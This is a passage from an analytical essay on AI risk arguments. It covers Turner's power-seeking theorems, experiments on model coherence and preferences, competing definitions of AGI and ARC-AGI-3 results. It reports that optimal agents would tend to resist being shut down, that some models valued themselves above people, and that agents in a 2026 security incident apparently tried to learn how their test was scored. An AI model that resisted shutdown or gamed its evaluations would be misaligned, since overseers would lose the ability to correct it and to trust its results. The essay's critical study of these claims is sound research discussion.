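Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. If the nearest ghost catches the player, the game ends on one particular screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. For most reward functions, an optimal player therefore avoids immediate death, even though hardly any of those functions resemble the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues saw this as a reply to critics who thought that fears of power-seeking machines came from imagining machines as people. They suggested that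 optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

### Objections to the theorem

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and David Thorstad have questioned how far such reasoning supports the argument that single-minded goal pursuit is dangerous. The reasoning has several difficulties even in the small case.

"Power" in the theorem means having options, and an agent can have more options without leaving anyone else with fewer. For example, the three end states on the right might be three rooms where a robot could park. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents would take power from others. They conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else. That is much closer to the claim Bostrom needs, but they did not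 prove it.

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. If a model of the world contains three distinct ways of being off and only one way of being on, the same arithmetic favours shutdown by three to one. In Pac-Man, the final screen records where everything was when the player died, so different deaths count as different outcomes, and a player who survives for now can still choose among many of them. The theorem predicts that the player will avoid dying immediately, but the player may still die a minute later. Defenders can reply that any realistic description will contain many more outcomes for a running machine than for one that is off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relies on a similar point, that an agent in the real world can bring about far more outcomes if it gains power. That seems right, but the result then depends on a judgement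 about the world that is not part of the mathematics.

The theorem shows that the tendency to keep options open is common, but not that an agent would accept large penalties to do so. In the small case with rewards between 0 and 1, suppose that going right brings a lasting penalty of 0.25, perhaps because people object. Going right is then best only about half the time. Bostrom would presumably answer that such penalties shrink as the machine becomes more capable, in which case the argument again depends on how powerful the machine is.

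Developers also try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random. A developer who deliberately gives shutdown the highest reward gets a machine that shuts down, no matter how many other reward functions are possible. Turner and colleagues accepted this, but thought it might be hard to find reward functions that do not encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. Their result is more worrying if developers get the reward wrong in some unpredictable way, because more of the possible errors will favour keeping options open than giving them up. Turning that into a probability for a real system would require knowing what kinds of mistakes developers make.

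### From optimal policies to trained systems

An optimal policy is the best one possible, but training doesn't necessarily produce it. Turner and colleagues noted that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement of optimality and extends the result to decision procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing their settings. These include every procedure in which the expected utility of the outcomes determines the choice. This answers the objection that no real agent is perfect. The small case suggests why perfection matters so little, since an agent that picked one of the four end states at random would also go right three times in four.

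It is harder to show that a trained system has the right kind of goal at all. During training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust the model's connections, but the finished model need not represent the reward or try to obtain it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* therefore predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Experiments are needed to determine how far they do so.

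There are theoretical reasons to expect language models to pursue a single goal imperfectly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that a language model is not an optimiser until further training makes it act like one. Only a tiny fraction of the ways such a system could behave amount to optimising one fixed goal, so developers are unlikely to get an optimiser without considerable effort. But companies are making that effort, because they want agents that finish long tasks. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents involved in that summer's Hugging Face security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored.

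### Whether models fail in a consistent way

A single-minded machine with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction every time. A machine without a stable goal should go wrong in a different direction each time. Hägele and colleagues used this difference to test current models. They gave each model the same question, usually at least 30 times, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

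Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers called the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the correct one.

On programming tasks, for example, they scored whether the model's code passed each test in a set. If the code passes a given test in three of ten attempts, the error is 0.7. The squared bias is 0.7², or 0.49, and the variance is the remaining 0.21, so error-incoherence is 0.21/0.7, or 0.3.

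They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface.

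| What changed | Task | Effect on error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | All of them | Rose |
| Larger Qwen3 model | Easy general-knowledge questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 model | The hardest general-knowledge questions | Stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend |
| Larger network | Imitating an optimiser | Rose |
| Larger allowance for reasoning | Science questions | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
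| Averaging several answers | Science questions | Fell |

The most consistent finding is that errors are more scattered in longer attempts. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were substantially more scattered.

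The imitation experiment bears most directly on the danger argument, because the researchers deliberately trained networks to pursue a goal. As the networks grew from about 47,000 parameters to 5 million, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the larger networks learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. They were still tiny compared with language models, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

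Hägele and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which one group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey had only 15 participants and is mostly evidence about people's impressions.

They concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because bias and variance do not measure goals. In the programming example, error-incoherence for a single test is the share of attempts that pass. A model that improves from never passing a test to passing it half the time is therefore rated as more incoherent. A model that always fails may be unable to pass the test, rather than pursuing a different goal.

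Variance can also shrink while making up a larger share of a model's error. If total error drops from 0.4 to 0.1 while variance's share rises from 50% to 80%, variance falls from 0.2 to 0.08. The model has become more reliable in absolute terms, and that reliability would help an agent pursue a bad goal as much as a good one.

The tests provide the least evidence about the kind of accident in the paperclip story, where people give an AI the wrong goal by mistake. Hägele and colleagues distinguish two sources of bias: a model may depart from its training objective, or that objective may differ from what the developers wanted. They believed that their tasks had little of the second problem. Hägele and colleagues worry that when developers do train a model on the wrong objective, this consistent error will come to dominate as models become more capable. Their results are therefore some evidence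 against a model developing and steadily pursuing an unintended goal of its own, but hardly any evidence against a model steadily pursuing a wrong goal that people gave it.

At least on self-preservation, one of the models, Sonnet 4, was very unlike Omohundro's robot. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked it a question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer nearly every time.

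### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found more consistency when they asked models to choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, showing each model two descriptions at a time and requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They varied the order of the options because a model may favour whichever comes first.

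In one test, Mazeika and colleagues looked for circular preferences of the kind Omohundro described, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose by tossing a coin would form such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models also had firmer preferences, and their answers depended less on how the question was framed.

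The other check was whether a single ranking could account for a model's choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If x's utility is higher by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers chose the utilities that best fitted a model's answers and then checked how well they predicted its other choices. The fit was better for larger models.

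Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of those values are alarming, including cases where models valued themselves above people. Their results on consistency are hard to dismiss as noise. The results also give some support to Omohundro's prediction, although he expected systems to remove circular preferences by rewriting themselves, and in this study those preferences became rarer as developers trained larger models.

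However, these rankings fall far short of showing that a model would behave like a paperclip maximiser. A model can answer "A" without giving anything up, and may not act on the same preference when a task makes that difficult. The ranking may also reflect what the model learned from human writing about which outcomes people consider better. Above all, a model can rank 500 outcomes consistently without having a single goal. Most people could consistently rank a pet parrot, a pay rise and a flooded kitchen without pursuing their top choice at the expense of everything else.

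The two sets of experiments are compatible because they require different things of a model. Choosing between two sentences takes one short answer, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models became more consistent on easy questions. The models they tested became less consistent over long chains of reasoning and action, which a plan to acquire unlimited resources would require. A model could therefore have stable preferences and still fail to pursue them through a long task. Developers are working hard to fix this weakness because it makes their agents less useful. If they succeed, safety will depend more on what the models prefer and whether those preferences have limits.

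## Definitions and measures of general intelligence

Researchers define general intelligence in at least six ways, which measure different things, from a person's rank among other people to the share of paid work a machine can do. The definitions also lead to different conclusions about the same machine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI by the loosest definitions but has not been shown to be AGI by most of the stricter ones, and nobody can score it under the most mathematical one. Few of the definitions are meaningful for a machine far beyond human ability, although both arguments are about such machines.

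### The g factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In large groups, scores on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial reasoning are nearly always positively correlated. Charles Spearman, who studied this pattern early in the twentieth century, attributed it to a general factor that he called g.

Psychologists extract g with a statistical method called factor analysis. In its simplest form, it treats each person's score on a test as:

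score = loading × g + a part specific to that test

A test's loading measures how closely it tracks g. If scores are on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Psychologists know only the correlations, so they work backwards to the loadings. In this example, the square of the first loading is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42, or 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Once they have the loadings, they can estimate each person's g from that person's scores.

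A review quoted in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) found that g predicts school achievement, job performance and even survival, and that it correlates with measurable features of the brain. But g is calculated from differences between people. If everyone were equally good at every task, there would be no correlations between test scores and therefore no g, though everyone could still think.

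In 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman that the correlations could arise without a general ability. Suppose the mind had thousands of small, unrelated abilities, and each test used a random half of them. Any two tests would share about half of their abilities, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would find a g, but it wouldn't correspond to any single thing in the mind. This doesn't prove that g is only a statistical pattern, but it does mean that the correlations alone can't show whether a general ability exists. José Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs that researchers introduce to organise the results.

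In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet compares g to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to be better at swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, so factor analysis would find a physical g too. This factor would be a fair summary of how fit someone is, but it wouldn't imply that a very fit person could handle any physical task, such as surviving on the surface of Venus.

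IQ scores above the human range have no clear meaning. IQ tests set the average score at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points. About one person in 80 billion would score 200, and only about 8 billion people are alive, so testers have nobody to calibrate that score on.

The tests are also not valid for machines. A vocabulary score is some evidence of a child's intelligence because the child had to learn the words. But a machine's designers choose its vocabulary, as Roitblat (2025) points out in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, and its training data contains many similar tests. As early as the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, but it used a method its programmer had worked out and written into it. Chollet says that in such cases the developers are really the ones taking the test.

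### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that didn't depend on people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
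- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, sometimes at random.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
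- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, which always lies between 0 and 1.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit in an environment's description. A 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 30-bit description gives about a billionth. Some weighting is needed because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the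 appeal to Occam's razor.

The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue gets a lot of reward at chess, but chess has a tiny weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a crude learner that records which actions brought rewards, takes the best one nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. A learner that remembers its last two actions scores higher, because it can discover, for instance, that a game gives a reward whenever it switches buttons. One that also looks two rewards ahead scores higher still.

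AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier, scores highest on this measure. It considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, but it gives the measure a clear meaning far above the human range, since the formula doesn't depend on human performance.

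### Why the universal measure gives no usable score

K makes the score hard to compute. Confirming that a description is the shortest possible requires ruling out every shorter program. But a program that is still running might yet print the right description, and no general method can tell whether it will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accepted that this made a practical test hard to build and worked on approximating the measure instead.

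Program length also depends on the programming language, or in the theory's terms, the reference machine. Legg and Hutter noted that a fixed translator can convert programs from one machine to another, so switching machines changes K by no more than the translator's length. The weights can still change greatly, since a translator only 20 bits long can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million.

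Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores. For example, an environment could give an agent the maximum reward forever if its first action is to press the left button, and nothing forever otherwise. On some reference machines, this environment has such a short program that it holds 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that starts by pressing left then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, no matter how well it would do elsewhere. An AIXI designed for another reference machine might press right and score near the bottom, while an agent that pressed left and then did nothing would score near the top. Leike and Hutter proved that for *any* agent a computer can run, including one that never does anything, some reference machine puts it as close to the top as you like.

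Such a machine can't be dismissed as one that nobody would choose, because the distortion is smaller than it looks. Every other environment keeps a thousandth of its old weight, which is the same as adding ten bits to its program. Researchers also have no accepted test for which machines are natural. One attempt to find a natural machine, by studying how easily machines simulate one another, failed. Requiring the chosen machine to have a short translator to some approved machine just moves the choice to the approved one. Leike and Hutter, the second of whom co-invented the measure, concluded that it is "entirely subjective". I think the measure still precisely defines a very general goal-achiever, but it can't rank two real AI systems of similar ability.

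### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For example, OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

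Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for its priors, experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is roughly how much the test differs from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

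Chollet's definition differs from Legg and Hutter's measure because it assesses intelligence "over a scope of tasks". Chollet thinks there is no such thing as intelligence across all possible tasks, and that people are more specialised than they think. People are good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple program at finding the longest. He therefore takes the range of things people can do as the scope. The definition extends above human level, since a machine could surpass people by learning faster within that range or by covering a wider one, but it doesn't settle how to rank two machines with different scopes.

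### The ARC tests

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests this kind of learning with puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only the basic knowledge of objects, agents, small numbers and geometry that people seem to be born with.

Models now solve nearly every problem in the original version of ARC. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether they have learned each rule well enough to reuse it on closely related problems. Accuracy also hides differences in efficiency, which Chollet set out to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

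The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

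The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. The two best scores also come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness.

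OpenAI had already reported in July that similar changes tripled the scores of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Even so, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admitted that it had done this too, and said the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%.

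The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players don't forget their thoughts between moves. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

With the adapter, Astra also learned efficiently, as measured by the number of actions it took. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Astra needed fewer than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence against the view that models can solve new problems only by brute force. But the test counts only actions taken inside the game, while Chollet's definition also takes into account what the player knew beforehand.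 Language models train on far more text than anybody could read, so Astra could beat people on this test and still learn less efficiently than they do under his definition.

### Definitions by human performance

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it doesn't specify how to count that work. If AI outperformed people at 60% of tasks and those tasks earned 40% of wages, it would meet the definition when work is counted by tasks but not by wages. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that the wording doesn't specify how much supervision the system may have, or at what cost and quality it must work. Automation could also change the result, because work that machines do cheaply may stop being valuable. The definition sets a threshold but provides no way to compare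 machines beyond it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that rate how well a system performs and, separately, how wide a range of tasks it covers. "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, "Competent" AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and "Expert" and "Virtuoso" AGI reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. The last level, "Superhuman", means better than everyone, so it would include both a machine slightly better than the best people and one a million times better. The researchers rated the language models of the time as "Emerging" and thought "Competent" was closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

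*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It draws on human intelligence testing, taking its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as having three layers, with g (general intelligence) at the top, then 16 broad abilities, then more than 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six broad abilities that are physical or sensory, drew ten from the rest and gave each 10% of the total score.

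| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The separate scores are more informative than the total, which hides that GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that is very rare in people. If the total were the lowest of the ten scores instead of their sum, both models would get zero. About half of GPT-5's points came from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Chollet argued in 2019 that tests of generality should leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing,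 because these abilities are hard to tell apart from skills.

A score of 100% is also a demanding standard. A professor who lost the ability to form new memories after a brain injury would fall short of it, though few people would say the professor no longer had general intelligence. The scale also stops at 100%, so it can't measure ability beyond that of a well-educated adult.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

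| Definition | What it measures | Meaning above the human range | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | Differences between people | None that anyone can calibrate | No valid score |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Yes, in theory | Nobody can compute it |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Efficiency at learning new skills | Yes, within a stated scope | Beats the human baseline on one test, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI |
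| OpenAI | Share of economically valuable work | Only "better than people" | Unproven |
| Google DeepMind | Percentile among skilled adults, and breadth | One level for everything above the best people | At least "Emerging"; "Competent" is unproven |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten tested abilities | None | No published score; at most 90% if it can't store long-term memories |

The verdicts differ partly because the same achievement can count for much more under one definition than under another. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Under the ten-ability definition, this adds nothing to the score because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. Under OpenAI's own definition, it matters only to the extent that people pay for that kind of work. Chollet would first want to know how much mathematical training went into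 the result.

The ARC-AGI-3 result is central to Chollet's definition, but it could add no more than three points to GPT-5's score for reasoning. It provides little evidence about performance in most paid work. It also doesn't show whether Astra would remember the games a week later, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

### Whether AGI already exists

Claims that AGI has arrived predate Astra. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. Aguilera Briones notes that critics largely agreed with the team about what the model did but disagreed about whether that was general intelligence. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues claimed that AI had already reached human-level intelligence.

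Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject that claim in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They interpret Chen and colleagues as saying that command of language is enough for intelligence, and respond with Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. This is a good test of adaptability in the physical world, but it won't persuade anyone who defines AGI by mental work alone, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

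Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term altogether. They argue that people aren't general either, since even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, plays badly compared with a computer. They conclude that any definition of general intelligence based on human abilities contradicts itself. But "general" doesn't have to mean universal. A general store doesn't sell everything, and customers still know what to expect from one. Goldfeder and colleagues' objection that the definitions can't all be about the same thing is much stronger.

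Aguilera Briones tested that complaint on a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded only under a definition based on performance at tasks of the claimant's choosing. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability definition and Chollet's definition, and it could not be judged under OpenAI's without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The claim sounds convincing because it uses the "well-educated adult" from a demanding definition but omits the requirement to match that adult across the full range of abilities. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Astra's results would make the verdict under Chollet's definition much closer.

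ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It praised Astra as a major advance but declined to call it AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Critics could fairly complain that a test is of limited use in deciding whether AGI exists if even a perfect score would not prove it. But ARC Prize said this before it knew the result, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra.

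Aguilera Briones concludes that people who use the term "AGI" are not all referring to the same thing. If they were all estimating one quantity, better evidence would bring their estimates closer. But learning efficiency, tested abilities and paid work are separate quantities, so two people can agree on every result Astra has produced and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Defenders of the term can reply that a machine able to learn and do any mental work as well as the best people would meet nearly all the definitions, regardless of which it met first. That is probably right, but it helps least with machines like Astra, which are well past some of the thresholds and short of others. Until a machine meets nearly all of them, companies can also choose which definition to use. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each use a working definition that suits their own plans, according to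 Aguilera Briones, and an announcement that AGI has arrived can affect share prices, regulation and contracts.

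## Whether intelligence is a single scale that extends beyond humans

In his 2014 book, Bostrom placed minds along a line that runs from a mouse through an ordinary person and Einstein to a superintelligence. Critics object that there is no such line, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. They are probably right that no single scale fits every mind, but a machine could still outdo people at nearly everything. Across today's AI models, scores on different tests are so closely correlated that one number predicts most of them. But that number only compares models with each other, so it can't be used to measure how far a model is above the best human.

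### Many kinds of thinking

The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the idea of a line in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He thought that people who expected superhuman AI soon were making five assumptions without evidence:

1. AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate.
2. Developers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like the human one.
3. They can make human intelligence in silicon.
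4. Intelligence can expand without limit.
5. A superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.

Kelly's main objection is that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and short-term memory, which vary separately. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. By his account, a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though it is much worse than people at most other things. He expected AI to develop in the same way, into hundreds of different minds that each exceed people at something but not at everything.

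Some of the five assumptions matter much less than others. A superintelligence would not have to think like a person, so it does not matter much whether silicon can reproduce human thought. Intelligence would not have to be unlimited either, as long as the limit is well above the human level. Kelly asked why people might not already be at the maximum, but he also wrote that calculators and search engines exceed people in certain dimensions, so people cannot be at the maximum in those. On solving problems, he argued that thinking can't replace experiments, and that experiments on living cells can't go faster than the cells respond. This would slow a superintelligence down but would not prevent anyone from building one. Kelly also could find no measure of AI ability that grew exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. METR's time horizon has since done so, although it measures the length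 of tasks and not intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accept that intelligence has no simple scale. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that animal intelligence has no simple scale either, yet people far outclass chimpanzees. This is a good answer to the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. People can cut down a squirrel's forest however well the squirrel remembers where its acorns are. But the gap between people and other animals is not evidence that another gap of that size exists above people. Kelly thought a second gap unlikely, though he admitted that he could be wrong.

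### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence belongs to a whole system that includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a civilisation, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. He wrote that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve its major problems, which suggested to him that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do. He concluded that civilisation as a whole might build an AI smarter than a person, but that this AI, like any one person, could not build something smarter than itself.

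Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He pointed out that people learn Go from centuries of recorded games and from stronger players, while the program AlphaGo Zero started with neither and surpassed all human players after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky also thought the limits of human geniuses told us little about the limits of machines, because all people have nearly the same brain. It would likewise be a mistake to infer that people can't build rockets because the smartest chimpanzees don't.

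He also cited Garry Kasparov's win in a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. If one brain can beat thousands that cooperate badly, a civilisation's achievements are not a firm limit on what a single mind could do.

However, Go is unusually favorable to Yudkowsky's argument. Its rules never change, so a program can produce as much experience as it needs by playing itself, but it can't produce the results of a drug trial that way. Chollet's objection is therefore strongest where learning depends on slow events in the outside world. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this, guessing that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold.

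The objection is weaker when the missing surroundings are knowledge and tools. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written and then connect them to computers, so these systems start with much of what Chollet said a lone brain would lack.

### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, argues that even human intelligence is not general. In late 2025 he called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In his view, people's intelligence feels general to them only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. For instance, they are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through many sequences of moves.

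Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every possible environment, while a general one, as Hassabis uses the term, could *learn* anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He accepted that any real system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from.

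Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The fraction is certainly tiny. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to assign a yes or a no to each combination. No brain or computer could store more than a tiny share of these assignments.

Both arguments prove too much. With enough time and memory, a 1980s home computer could also compute anything computable, but nobody thought it was generally intelligent. And nearly all of those 10³⁰⁸ assignments are patternless lists of answers that no one would want to learn, so failing to learn them is hardly a limitation.

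Hassabis had a better argument when he pointed out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Human ability evidently extends far beyond the problems that shaped it. People are therefore highly, though not completely, general, and a machine might be more general still.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Several critics support their case with theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that if one algorithm does better than another on one class of problems, it must do worse on the rest, so all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. This seems to rule out general intelligence.

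For example, suppose a program sees two coin flips and has to guess the third. A program that always guesses a repeat of the second flip is right for four of the eight possible sequences (HHH, THH, HTT and TTT), and one that always guesses the opposite is right for the other four. Any other rule also gets four out of eight, because each opening pair continues once with heads and once with tails.

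But this average gives every sequence equal weight. If the coin is bent and lands heads 90% of the time, the first program is right 82% of the time and the second only 18%. Weighting all sequences equally assumes that the past contains no information about the future. If that were true, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would still be as likely to land tails next as heads. Nobody could learn anything, so people would do no better than chimpanzees or random guessing. In the real world, the past is a useful guide, and people learn far more from it than chimpanzees do.

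Yudkowsky used a formula called Laplace's rule of succession to show that some learners are nevertheless more general than others. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives this probability of heads on the next flip:

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

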